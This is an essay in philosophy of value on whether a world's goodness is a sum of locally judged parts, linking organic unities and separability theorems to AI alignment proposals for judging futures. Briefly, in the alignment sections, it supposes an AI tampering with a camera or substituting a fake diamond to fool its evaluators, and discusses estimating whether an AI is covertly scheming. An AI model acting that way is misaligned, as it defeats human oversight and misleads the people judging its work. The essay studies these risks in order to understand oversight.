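# Whether the value of a complex world decomposes into locally evaluable parts

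## What it means to judge a world piece by piece

Judging a world piece by piece means dividing a description of how things might be into parts, asking people how good each part is, and using their answers to judge the whole. This bears on an old dispute in moral philosophy about whether the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. In 1903 G. E. Moore warned against assuming that it is. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, introduces the dispute with an everyday case. Both a day and a life can go well or badly for a person. Since a life consists only of its days, the simplest view, though disputed, is that its value is the sum of theirs.

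The answer matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, because some of their proposals require evaluating futures far too detailed for any person to survey. The researchers hope to build these evaluations from human judgments of small pieces.

### Why alignment proposals need verdicts on whole worlds

An AI that plans has to compare the futures its actions could lead to. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The AI that runs it searches through many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video people would approve. People judge the predicted outcome instead of the plan because many of the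 sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow.

With a diamond in a room, the outcome at least fits on a screen. A future in which AI systems have run the economy for a century does not. Christiano and colleagues consider simply asking the AI how good the consequences of an action are, and they think the question reaches too far. The goodness of a very long-term future turns on facts that an AI could not explain to present-day people, and on concepts that people don't yet have. Their example is whether some alien form of life matters morally. (Their own way out is to let people judge what happens to them in the near term and leave the larger question to wiser successors.)

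John Wentworth describes a cruder version of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Suppose an AI shows him pictures from several possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. Unless the AI already treats genocide as important enough to point out, he probably won't notice it, and he will rank that world the same as one without a genocide. If a few mass graves do appear in pictures of news broadcasts, and he ranks those worlds lower, the AI may learn that he prefers genocides that stay out of the news. Ranking the AI's proposed actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because he can't predict everything the actions would do. Yet he values the happiness of people he will never meet, so what he values depends on the state of the whole world, and he can examine only small parts of it.

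Several proposals try to build an overall judgment from smaller ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two of them, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, which split a hard evaluation into simpler problems that people can supervise and recombine. In iterated amplification, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, the combined answers to the easier questions serve as a training signal for the hard one, so a model learns from a judgment that no single person made. In a third proposal, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the hope that a judge could tell whether an output is flawed by evaluating a single point on which the argument depends.

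These are methods for hard questions in general. The question "Which of these futures is better?" is among the hardest, and its answer may not consist of smaller answers.

### Four valleys

In a simple invented example, a world has four valleys, and the people of each valley follow one of two ways of life, A or B. Each valley is worth 10 on its own, whichever way its people live. The world gains 8 if both ways of life survive in it. So a world where all four valleys follow A (AAAA) is worth 40, and a world where two follow A and two follow B (AABB) is worth 48.

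A *world state* is a complete description of how things are, or of how a whole history goes. In this example, four letters are enough to specify one. A *part* is a piece of a world state that a judge is asked to evaluate. Here each part is a valley, but in other cases it could be a person, a period, an attribute such as health, or a small group of these. A *local judgment* is a human verdict on one part, made without seeing the rest of the world. If one judge is sent to each valley, all four will report 10 in both AAAA and AABB.

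An *aggregation rule* turns local judgments into a judgment of the whole. The obvious rule is to add them up, but a rule could also average them or take the lowest. No rule that uses only the four numbers can work here, because it would have to return 40 in one case and 48 in the other from the same input.

Asking the judges a different question does not always recover the world's value. Suppose each judge knows everything about the other valleys and reports what the world would lose if their own valley disappeared. Suppose also that the bonus of 8 would still apply to a world of three valleys. In AAAB, the judge in the lone B valley answers 18 and the other three answer 10 each, which gives the correct total of 48. In AABB, each way of life has two valleys, so both would survive the loss of any one valley. All four judges truthfully answer 10, and the total of 40 leaves out the bonus.

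| World | Sum of local judgments | Sum of what the loss of each valley would cost | Value of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| AAAB | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| AABB | 40 | 40 | 48 |

The extra 8 in AABB belongs to the four valleys together and not to any one of them. *Holism* is the view that some value belongs to wholes in this way, and so is not the sum of the values their parts have on their own. Philosophers who follow Moore call such wholes organic unities. The view is contested, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, a paper in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, casts doubt on Moore's principle. A sceptic might also say that variety has value only if it benefits somebody, through trade or through pleasure in other people's songs, and that the 8 therefore belongs inside the valleys, but the example stipulates that it does not.

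*Interaction* is a weaker notion. Parts interact when the value one adds depends on the state of another. Switching the fourth valley from A to B raises the world's value by 8 if the other three are AAA, lowers it by 8 if they are BBB, and leaves it unchanged if they are mixed.

That also settles whether the valleys are *separable*. Separability is the condition that the ranking of options for some parts does not depend on how the unaffected parts are. The best way of life for the fourth valley is B beside AAA and A beside BBB, so the condition fails. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the exact version for the case where the parts are individual lives. Let X and Y be two possible populations, and let Z be a group that exists whichever of them comes about. A ranking is separable if, for every choice of X, Y and Z,

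X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y.

A judge whose ranking is separable can compare two worlds while ignoring whatever they have in common. Average utilitarianism, the view that a world is as good as the average welfare of those in it, doesn't allow this. Suppose one option is a single person at welfare 5 and the other is two people at welfare 4 each. On their own, the single person is better, with an average of 5 to 4. But if both worlds also contain the same hundred people at welfare 1, the averages become 105/101 (about 1.04) and 108/102 (about 1.06), so the pair is better. On total utilitarianism, which adds welfare up, the pair is better by 3 with or without the hundred.

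*Additivity* is stronger than separability. It requires that the value of the whole be a sum of values contributed independently by its parts. In the notation of Tarsney and Thomas,

V(X) = Σ X(w) f(w),

where the sum runs over welfare levels w, X(w) is the number of people at level w, and f(w) is what one life at that level contributes. Every additive view is separable. The reverse can fail, though not often among the views that philosophers discuss. Tarsney and Thomas mention critical-level leximin, a view on which the interests of the worse off take absolute priority, as one that is separable without being additive in this sense. Theorems lead from separability to a sum only with further conditions, chiefly that the ranking compares every pair of options and that enough small differences can outweigh a large one.

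No choice of values for individual valleys can repair the valley example. If each valley contributed an amount that depended only on its own letter, AAAA and AABB together would be worth the same as AAAB and AABA together, because each valley has the same two letters across either pair. But the first pair is worth 40 + 48 = 88, and the second is worth 48 + 48 = 96.

### Three claims that come apart

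Proposals to judge a world by its parts can rely on three claims: that the world's value decomposes into the values of its parts, that people can judge each part correctly without context, and that someone can combine those judgments reliably. Similarly, a shopper adding up a grocery bill assumes that the cost of the basket is the sum of the prices, that each price tag is right whatever else is in the basket, and that the till adds correctly. Evidence for one of the three claims is easy to mistake for evidence for the others.

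In the valleys, people judge each part perfectly well, but the value of the whole does not split into values of the parts. Whether the verdicts can be combined depends on what the judges report. No rule can get every world right from the four numbers alone. But if each judge also reports the valley's letter, a clerk can get all sixteen possible worlds right by adding the numbers and then adding 8 if both letters occur. So judging piece by piece can still work when the value doesn't split. However, the clerk had to know beforehand that variety matters, which facts would reveal it, and how much it is worth. Somebody had to judge that by considering the whole world rather than any single valley.

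The SmartVault has the opposite problem. Only one thing in it matters, so its value doesn't need to be split into parts and recombined. The judge can still get it wrong, because the judge sees only a video and the AI may have replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could get past those too. The judge also misses the unreported genocide in *The Pointers Problem*, because the deaths are not in the pictures. A purely additive view can easily condemn the genocide, since the deaths count just as much whatever happens elsewhere.

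Missing context can mislead a judge even without tampering. In a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, people judged claims about film reviews from short quotations. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The reviewer meant immature adults, as a reader of the whole review could work out (one of the characters is a college graduate), but the clues were scattered and hard to condense into a short quotation. That claim concerned fact rather than value, but a judge of one valley could make the same mistake, because a quiet village looks much the same whether its people are content or afraid to speak.

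According to Bowkis and colleagues, current proposals assume that a single person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. They doubt this for hard research tasks, where experts will still disagree on some of the small questions. Splitting a task is still worth doing if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true.

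Their paper also has the clearest example of sound parts producing a wrong total. In it, people must use safety evidence to estimate the probability that a new AI system is "scheming", meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Ten research papers each give some evidence that it is not. If people treat the papers as independent, scheming looks unlikely. But if all ten share an assumption about how such systems work, the true probability may be much higher, even though no paper contains an error beyond the uncertainty it states. Checking the papers two at a time won't necessarily expose the problem, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Relying on a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but if an AI picks them, people have to trust its choice.

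The same thing can happen in the valleys without the bonus for variety, when the value is a plain sum. Suppose each judge correctly reports that their valley is worth 10 but has a one in ten chance of a blight that would leave it worth nothing. If the blights are independent, the chance of losing all four valleys is one in ten thousand. If all four valleys plant the same seed and one blight would strike them all, the chance is one in ten. The expected total is 36 in both cases, so it can be calculated without knowing the correlation. But a safety assessment has to supply figures like the risk of losing all four valleys, and that risk depends on the correlation.

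Even the choice of how to pool opinions can matter a good deal. Several people judged each step in Ought's experiment, and Ought tried different ways of turning the same answers into a verdict. The method classified 67% of the claims correctly when it used nearly the lowest estimate for each step and set a low bar for passing, but only 55% when it used the middle estimate and set a high bar. This gap makes it hard to say how good the individual judgments were, though the judges disagreed too widely for this to be a case of sound judgments badly combined.

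Writers have responded to these difficulties with five views. The first is that value is a sum over parts, and the second is that some value belongs to wholes and relations. The third falls between these two and allows parts to interact, but only a few at a time. The last two put less weight on the structure of value. One would divide the work of judging even where value itself is indivisible, and the other would have people judge only what is near and delegate the rest. Proponents of these views disagree about whether holistic values still matter in a very large world, whether people's judgments of parts match their judgments of wholes, and how well evaluation by parts has worked in experiments.

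## The view that value is a sum over parts

People who think that value is a sum usually start from the claim that nothing makes a world better unless it is better for somebody. The economist John Harsanyi wanted an ethics with no room for "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". Earlier utilitarians, including Mill and Sidgwick, took it for granted that value adds up. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for this, in a 1955 paper.

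If value is a sum over individuals, then a change that affects only Ann and Bob should be good or bad because of what it does to them, and we should be able to judge it without knowing how Cat is doing. This property is called separability across people. The case for a sum combines an argument that value is separable in this way with a mathematical proof that separable value must be additive. The proof is more secure than the argument.

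### Three ways of adding

Additive views all score a population by V(X) = Σ X(w) f(w), and they differ only in their choice of f, the function that gives the contribution of one life at each welfare level. Total utilitarianism sets f(w) = w. Critical-level utilitarianism sets f(w) = w − c, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level c, and the value of a world is its total welfare minus c times the number of people. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the badly off. Tarsney and Thomas define it as any additive view whose f always rises with welfare and is concave, which means that an extra unit of welfare never counts for more when it goes to someone better off. (Total utilitarianism is the limiting case, where the unit always counts the same.) The square root is one such function. Here are the scores of three invented populations:

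| Population | Total welfare | Critical level of 2 | Square root of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people at 9 | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| One person at 25, one at 0 | 25 | 21 | 5 |
| Twenty people at 1 | 20 | −20 | 20 |

The three views rank these populations in three different orders. But adding the same group to all three populations changes every score in a column by the same amount, so each view's ranking stays the same, as separability requires.

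Defenders of additive views disagree most about cases like the one in the table's bottom row. Total utilitarianism implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one made up entirely of lives barely worth living, provided it is large enough. A positive critical level blocks this conclusion because lives barely worth living then count against a world. But it also implies that adding lives worth living can be worse than adding lives of misery. In the table, adding twenty people at welfare 1 is exactly as bad as adding two people in misery at −8, since each of the twenty scores −1 and each of the two scores −10. With a twenty-first person at welfare 1, the group whose lives are all worth living becomes the worse addition. Tarsney and Thomas think such consequences are arguably a greater drawback than the Repugnant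 Conclusion.

These are disagreements about what to add up. All parties to them accept that the contribution of one life doesn't depend on the others.

### Ancient Egypt and the decision to have a child

The best-known argument for separability is an objection to average utilitarianism. On that view, a child with a good life improves the world only if the child's welfare is above the average for everyone who ever lives. Whether a couple should have a child therefore depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. If the Egyptians lived very well, having the child may make the world worse. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit added the Egyptian example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

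Egypt seems irrelevant because the couple can't affect it and have nothing to do with it. The same reasoning applies to aliens in a distant galaxy. Anyone who treats every unaffected person as irrelevant has accepted separability.

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, share the intuition about Egypt but don't think it commits anyone to accepting separability. They describe an egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people who stand in some significant relationship, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. On this view, perhaps the couple ought not to have a child whose life would be slightly good but much worse than the lives around it. That violates separability, because the neighbours' welfare matters even though the choice doesn't affect it. The view may be wrong, but it isn't absurd in the way that consulting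 Egyptologists is, because the neighbours are plainly connected to the child.

This reply seems right. The Egyptian case is evidence against letting strangers' lives affect the verdict, but full separability also excludes neighbours' lives. A defender of the sum needs a further argument for excluding neighbours, and Harsanyi's individualism is the obvious candidate.

However, the reply doesn't make it easy to divide the world into self-contained communities and add up their values. Tarsney and colleagues point out that morally significant relationships aren't transitive. A woman may have such a relationship with her grandmother, who had one with her own grandmother, and so on back to ancient Egypt, but the woman has none with any ancient Egyptian. Any division into communities will therefore separate some people who have such a relationship or group together some who don't.

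The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed taking the average welfare of the people born in each period and summing these averages to get the value of a population. The welfare of ancient Egyptians then no longer affects whether a couple today should have a child. But suppose that two people are born in the first period, with lifetime welfare of 21 and 31, and one in the second, with 11. The averages are 26 and 11, so the score is 37. Now delay the birth of the person at 21 until the second period, and make everybody worse off by 1. The first period contains one person at 30, and the second contains people at 10 and 20, who average 15. The score rises to 45, although the same three people exist and each is worse off. A sum over the wrong parts can therefore favor a change that harms everyone. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that a birth cohort isn't the sort of thing that has interests of its own.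 Economists who model climate policy often use similar formulas, partly for computational convenience.

### How separability forces a sum

In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959, published 1960), Debreu found the general connection between separability and addition. His theorem concerns a person's ranking of bundles of goods. As Bergstrom presents it in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, if at least three goods affect the ranking, a sum of separate scores, one for each good, can represent it if and only if every group of goods is separable from the rest. The theorem also applies when the "goods" are people, and Marcus Fleming had already proved a version for that case in 1952.

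Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with three people who like fruit. Adding some invented numbers shows how a sum can come out when nobody has put one in. Ann likes apples, Bob likes bananas and Cat likes coconuts. A judge considers only which changes are equally good, and decides that each of these changes is exactly as good as giving Ann her first apple:

- taking Bob from 0 bananas to 1, from 1 to 3, or from 3 to 6
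- taking Cat from 0 coconuts to 2, from 2 to 5, or from 5 to 9

The steps grow because fruit matters less to people who already have plenty. Now compare an outcome where Bob has 6 bananas and Cat has 2 coconuts with one where Bob has 1 banana and Cat has 9 coconuts. The judge has never considered this pair. But a chain of small trades connects them:

| Trade | Ann's apples | Bob's bananas | Cat's coconuts |
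|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Bob down a step, Ann up | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ann down a step, Cat up | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Bob down a step, Ann up | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ann down a step, Cat up | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is exactly as good as the row above it. The first trade, for example, involves only Bob and Ann. The judge may have made that comparison when Cat had no coconuts, but by separability it still holds when Cat has two. So the last outcome is as good as the first. Counting steps gives the same result, since the first outcome totals 3 + 1 and the last totals 1 + 3. The utilities in the theorem are just these counts. With a small enough step as the unit, the same method can compare any two outcomes.

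The theorem needs three people because separability applies only when a trade leaves somebody out, as every trade in the proof does. Without Ann, Bob and Cat would be the only people in the world, and each trade would involve everyone.

Bergstrom gives a numerical example in which bundles of two goods can't be ranked by adding a score for each good. Let the value of x units of one good and y units of the other be x + y + xy². More of either good is always better, so each good is separable on its own. The bundles (1, 1) and (3, 0) are both worth 3, and the bundles (3, 2) and (8, 1) are both worth 17. If the ranking came from a score for the first good plus a score for the second, adding these two equalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides would make (1, 2) exactly as good as (8, 0). But their values are 7 and 8. This cancellation follows from separability when there are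 three goods, but has to be an extra assumption when there are only two.

Some formulas appear to involve an interaction even though the ranking they represent is additive. Bergstrom's example is 1 + x + y + xy. Raising x from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the value when y is 0 and adds 4 when y is 3. But the formula equals (1 + x)(1 + y), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing how bundles rank. In the valleys example, however, the better way of life for the fourth valley depends on the other three, and a change of scale cannot remove that dependence because it preserves which of two worlds is better.

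Debreu's condition is demanding because it applies to every group of parts. Excluding the empty group and the whole, four parts form 14 groups, and twenty parts form more than a million. W. M. Gorman found a shortcut in 1968. He proved that if two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, then their union is also separable, as are their overlap, the remainder of each group, and the two remainders together. For four valleys in a row, it is therefore enough to check the three pairs of neighbours, and for twenty valleys, the nineteen pairs. The shortcut requires separability in a strict sense, roughly that an improvement within a group always improves the whole. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where the groups are separable only in a weaker sense and the theorem fails.

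The theorems have other premises, and some of them matter for judging worlds. The judge must be able to compare any two outcomes, and the comparisons must be consistent. Small changes can't cause sudden jumps in the ranking, which excludes views that give one person's interests absolute priority over another's. The parts must also vary finely enough for trades to balance. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* notes that the classical theorems require this of every part, and calls their requirements unnecessarily strong. Valleys with only two settings, A and B, don't meet them. (There are two styles of proof, one topological like Debreu's and one algebraic. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, argues for the algebraic one.)

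Finally, any condition of one part must be able to occur alongside any condition of the others. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a similar assumption in Harsanyi's work harmless, because ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible. The assumption is more of a problem if the description of one part mentions another. If Ann's condition includes being richer than Bob, it can't occur in a world where Bob is the richest person alive.

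### When the number of people can change

Debreu's theorem assumes a fixed list of parts. If the parts are a fixed list of people, adding 5 to everyone's score doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, because every outcome gains the same amount. More generally, *The Separability Theorems* (Broome 2017) explains that an additive scale can be stretched or shifted without changing the ranking it represents. But when the number of people varies, adding 5 to the score of every life favours larger populations, so an additive theory has to specify which lives contribute exactly zero.

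Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed the version of the theorem for changing populations, and Teruji Thomas examined it again in 2022. Tarsney and colleagues list its premises. Besides separability, they are anonymity (it doesn't matter who has which welfare level), completeness (the ranking covers every pair of populations), the Pareto principle (what is better for some and worse for nobody is better) and continuity. Together they imply that

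V(X) = Σ X(w) [g(w) − g(c)],

where g rises with welfare and c is the critical level. All three columns of the earlier table have this form.

Giving up a premise allows other views. Without completeness, one can hold critical-range utilitarianism, which is still separable and says that adding lives within a certain range of low positive welfare makes the world neither better nor worse. Without continuity, one can give the worst off absolute priority. Budolfson (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, reports that a surprisingly limited set of coherent criteria remains once economists adopt the standard axioms, and that these criteria often agree in their recommendations. No theorem supplies g or c, so somebody has to judge how much priority the badly off deserve and how good a life must be before adding it improves the world.

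### People, times and states of nature

A view can be additive over one kind of part but not another. According to a University of Oxford biography, John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) examines how goods in three "dimensions" (people, times and states of nature) make up overall goodness. States of nature are the different ways an uncertain situation could turn out.

Adding across states of nature is standard in the theory of rational choice. The value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Harsanyi showed that this way of adding, with one more premise, leads to adding across people. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of winning a prize. In one lottery they win or lose together, and in another exactly one of them wins. Each has the same chance of winning in both lotteries, so neither lottery is better for anyone. Harsanyi's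 premise is that the lotteries are then equally good overall. If both losing has a value of zero, the first lottery is worth half the value of both winning, and the second is worth half the value of Ann winning alone plus half the value of Bob winning alone. Since the lotteries are equally good, the value of both winning is the sum of the values of each winning alone.

An egalitarian can object to Harsanyi's premise. Ann and Bob are certain to end up equal in the first lottery and unequal in the second, which may seem worse even though neither can complain beforehand. Some critics therefore accept the premise when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles. Amartya Sen objected instead that the theorem adds up utilities, which need not be amounts of well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept this objection. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people at 5 have a total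 utility of about 4.5, while a pair at 10 and 0 has about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. So without an account of how utility relates to well-being, the theorem is as compatible with prioritarianism as with utilitarianism.

Broome, in *The value of living longer*, thinks it plausible that lives are separable from each other but implausible that times are. He imagines a country where exactly two people are alive at any moment and everyone is equally well off. In one version of its history, people live twice as long as in the other. The two histories match at every moment, because the length of a life doesn't appear at any single moment, so anyone who treats times as separable has to call them equally good. Yet the history with longer lives seems better.

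One can deny that the longer lives are better. Someone who adds up all the welfare enjoyed by anyone at any time will see no difference between one long life and several short ones that fill the same years. Broome calls this kind of view separatism. He rejects it as implausible, but allows that Parfit's doubts about the importance of personal identity might lead someone towards it.

Another response is to count the length of a person's whole life towards how well off they are at each moment of it. Broome calls this dispersing the value, and he tests it with a second pair of histories, again with two people alive at each moment. In the first, everybody lives for two years. In the second, somebody with a three-year life is always alive alongside somebody with a one-year life. Twelve years of living are divided among six people in the first history and eight in the second, so anyone who values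 longevity should prefer the first. But the method ranks the two histories equal, because the lengths of the lives in progress add up to four years at every moment of both (2 + 2 and 3 + 1). It fails because people who live longer are present at more moments, so it counts them more often.

Economists who discount future welfare face the same difficulty. The Global Priorities Institute's *Population, separability, and discounting* explains that they treat all welfare as having a date, which makes times separable and the value of extending someone's life hard to account for.

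Dispersal can work for other values. Broome argues that inequality is bad because it is unfair to particular people, so its badness belongs in the account of how their lives go. He is more cautious about biodiversity, whose value may or may not be part of anyone's well-being. He thinks a theorist has to show in each case that the value belongs to the individuals. One can always split a known total among them, but that doesn't help to find the total. In the valleys example, one could credit each valley in AABB with 2 of the 8 points for variety, but only after evaluating the whole world to find that there were 8.

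The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends additivity by a similar move. Kant apparently thought that happiness is good in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one, which looks like a case where values don't add. Schwarz replies that another value is probably present, that of people getting what they deserve, and that the values do add once we include it. He regards additivity less as a substantive claim than as a constraint on thinking systematically about value. That may be good advice for a theorist, but it doesn't help much with local judgment, because a judge who sees only the happiness or only the virtue can't tell whether the person is getting what they deserve.

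Additivity over people therefore doesn't justify scoring the moments of one life separately and adding up the scores. The events in a life are even less suitable as parts. Broome notes that the value of a tetanus injection depends on when the patient last had one, and the value of reading a book depends on the reader's education. If lives are separable and times are not, a whole life is the smallest part that a judge can safely score separately.

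### What separability would give a local judge

If lives are separable, a judge can ignore everyone a choice doesn't affect. Fleming valued separability for this reason. People know almost nothing about far-future inhabitants of the Earth, or about Martians if there are any, but separability lets them disregard this ignorance when their choices don't affect those lives. A judge who knew about only one town could compare two futures that differ only in what happens there.

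The judge still has to know who is unaffected, which is a question of fact. Fleming and Harsanyi stressed that a person whose income stays the same may still be affected, because people may care how their income compares with other people's. If everyone else on Ann's street becomes rich, her life may change even though her bank balance doesn't. A judge who received only the files of people whose own circumstances had changed would miss her, even on an additive view.

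Separability would also let a judge learn weights from small trades. Bergstrom observes that on an additive view, the rate at which bananas for George make up for bananas for Hazel doesn't depend on how happy Isobel is. The judge can therefore work out the rate once, in a simple case, and use it in every world that contains George and Hazel. If ten regions can each be in one of ten conditions, there are ten billion possible worlds, far too many to compare directly. An additive ranking needs only ten scores for each region, a hundred in all.

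Because so many verdicts are derived from the first few comparisons, those comparisons are very important. In the fruit example, the judge never compared the two outcomes directly, and the verdict came entirely from smaller comparisons. If the judge had undervalued Bob's bananas by a tenth in those comparisons, the error would have affected the estimated value of every world containing Bob, and it would have been counted a billion times in a world with a billion people like him.

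## The view that some value belongs to wholes and relations

Every local judgment of value could be correct and their sum still wrong, if some of the value belongs to the parts together. Moore thought that people who overlook this make the worst mistakes in comparing goods. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that two good things together may be worth immensely more than the sum of their separate values, and that two bad things together may be much worse than their sum. He also held that things that are neither good nor bad by themselves may form a whole of great value.

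Moore's example is a person's consciousness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness doesn't seem to be worth much by itself either, since many everyday experiences have hardly any value, even when there is nothing wrong with the things experienced. So if awareness always added the same amount of value, awareness of beauty would be worth little, but Moore thought it was worth a great deal. In invented numbers, a painting might be worth 1, awareness 1, and somebody's awareness of the painting 50, which leaves 48 that belongs to neither part.

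The idea may not have been new. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, quotes Thomas Baldwin's remark that F. H. Bradley had already stated the principle. Moore took the word "organic" from admirers of Hegel, but he dropped most of what they meant by it. They held that a part has no meaning or significance apart from its whole. Moore thought this contradicted itself, because anyone who calls an arm part of a body must already be able to pick out the arm. On his own account, a part has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it. (A pair of stones is two in number, he notes, but neither stone is two.)

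On Moore's view, therefore, a judge who sees only one part of a world can correctly judge whether that part is good in itself. Moore's test for this, the isolation method that *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* discusses, is to imagine the thing existing quite alone, and the local judge is in much the same position. But adding up these judgments can give the wrong value for the whole.

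### The additive fallacy

Moral philosophers often work out how much something matters in one simple case and rely on the result everywhere, as separability would allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an example by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and Smith's behaviour seems no worse. Rachels infers that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, so if typical killings are worse, something else about them must be the reason.

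Shelly Kagan attacked this inference in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). Rachels moves from "the difference contributes nothing in this pair of cases" to "the difference contributes nothing in any pair". That step is valid if the moral status of an act is a sum of separate contributions, one from each factor, because each contribution then stays the same whatever the other factors are. But the factors might combine differently. Suppose an act is exactly as bad as the worst thing about it, and that murderous intent scores 10, killing 6 and letting die 1:

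| Badness of the act | Killing | Letting die |
|---|---|---|
| With murderous intent | 10 | 10 |
| Without it | 6 | 1 |

Smith and Jones are in the top row, where killing and letting die are equally bad because the intent is worse than either. In the bottom row, killing is six times as bad as letting die. Someone who used the top row to judge how much this difference matters would misjudge every case in the bottom row.

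Kagan also pointed out that the method can give contradictory results. One can describe another pair of cases, just as closely matched as Rachels's, in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If one matched pair is enough to settle the question, then killing is both worse and not worse than letting die. And he asked why anyone should expect the factors to add when they could just as well multiply.

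None of this proves that the factors interact. Rachels could say that whenever the killing in a pair of cases seems worse, the cases also differ in some other way that their author overlooked, and it is hard to write two cases that differ in only one way. But he would have to identify that other difference in each pair. Until he does, his verdict on Smith and Jones is evidence only about cases like theirs, in which each man wants his cousin dead.

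### Worlds whose parts match

The best support for holism would be pairs of worlds that differ in value although their parts are equally good. Equality provides one such pair. Suppose Ann and Bob live through two periods. In one history, Ann has 10 and Bob has 0 in the first period, and they swap in the second. In the other, Ann has 10 and Bob has 0 in both periods. A judge who sees one period at a time, without names, always finds one person at 10 and another at 0. But over their whole lives, Ann and Bob get 10 each in the first history, while Ann gets 20 and Bob gets 0 in the second. Anyone who cares about equality between whole lives will prefer the first.

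The example is a problem for a sum over periods, but a sum over people can handle it. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of lifetime welfare gives the first history about 6.3 and the second about 4.5. A strict egalitarian's view, that it is good in itself for people to be equally well off, is harder to fit into a sum over people. Raising Bob from 5 to 8 closes a gap if Ann is at 8 and opens one if Ann is at 5. The prioritarian gives Bob's gain the same value in both cases, because that value depends only on how badly off he was. The egalitarian gives it more value when Ann is at 8, so its value can't be worked out from information about Bob alone.

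Critics of egalitarianism object that it implies there is something good about levelling down. If Ann is at 8 and Bob at 5, cutting Ann to 5 removes the inequality but helps nobody. An egalitarian can reply that the result is better in one respect and much worse overall. This reply will not satisfy people who accept Harsanyi's individualism, because they don't see how a change could be better in any respect if it is better for no one.

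Variety raises a similar dispute. Some philosophers think that a life of suitably different days is better than a life spent repeating one day, even if the days are equally good and equally numerous. Heathwood describes the sceptical reply that sameness is bad because it causes boredom, and that people who feel the repetitive life must be worse are responding to this usual effect. That reply is less convincing in a case from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which fills the universe with a single excellent experience, replayed until the end of time. Nobody there is bored, and a judge who examined any hour would find it excellent.

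The sceptic can still say that readers imagine how bored they would be and project this onto minds that don't get bored. That may explain some of the horror, but the future also seems to lack things that a richer one would contain, and their absence can be a loss even if it bothers nobody. It also matters where the repetition occurs, because a judge who reads one whole life at a time will notice if a person lives the same day again and again, but not if a billion people all live the same varied and happy life.

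The order of events in a life can matter as well. A life whose ten years are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 has the same total, 55, as a life with those years in reverse, but many people think the improving life is better, a view that Heathwood traces to David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991). Fred Feldman's work suggests that an upward trajectory usually brings other benefits, which may explain the intuition even if a life's value is just the sum of its parts. A defender of the sum could even accept that trajectory matters and give later years more weight. If each year's value is multiplied by its position in the sequence, the improving life scores 385 and the declining one 220.

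Velleman has another example that no such weighting can handle. In one life, ten years of unhappy marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the couple stay together, learn from their troubles and become happy. The years can be equally good in both lives and come in the same order, yet in the second life the bad years contributed to the good ones, and in the first they were a waste. A clerk with a list of yearly scores couldn't distinguish the lives even if the list were in order. (How people in fact rate whole lives is a matter for experiments.)

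In the case of friendship, a judge who looks at one person may lack information about somebody else. Suppose that Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan each care deeply about one of the others and believe that this person feels the same about them. In one world, Ann and Bob care about each other, and so do Cat and Dan. In another, Ann cares about Bob, Bob about Cat, Cat about Dan and Dan about Ann, and nobody reveals that they don't return the affection. In both worlds, each of the four loves somebody, is loved by somebody, and feels content. Separate interviews would go the same way in both, though the second world contains no real friendship. An individualist can say that real friendship is good *for* the friends, so the first world is better for all four. That keeps value a sum over people, but a judge who meets only Ann still can't tell which world she lives in.

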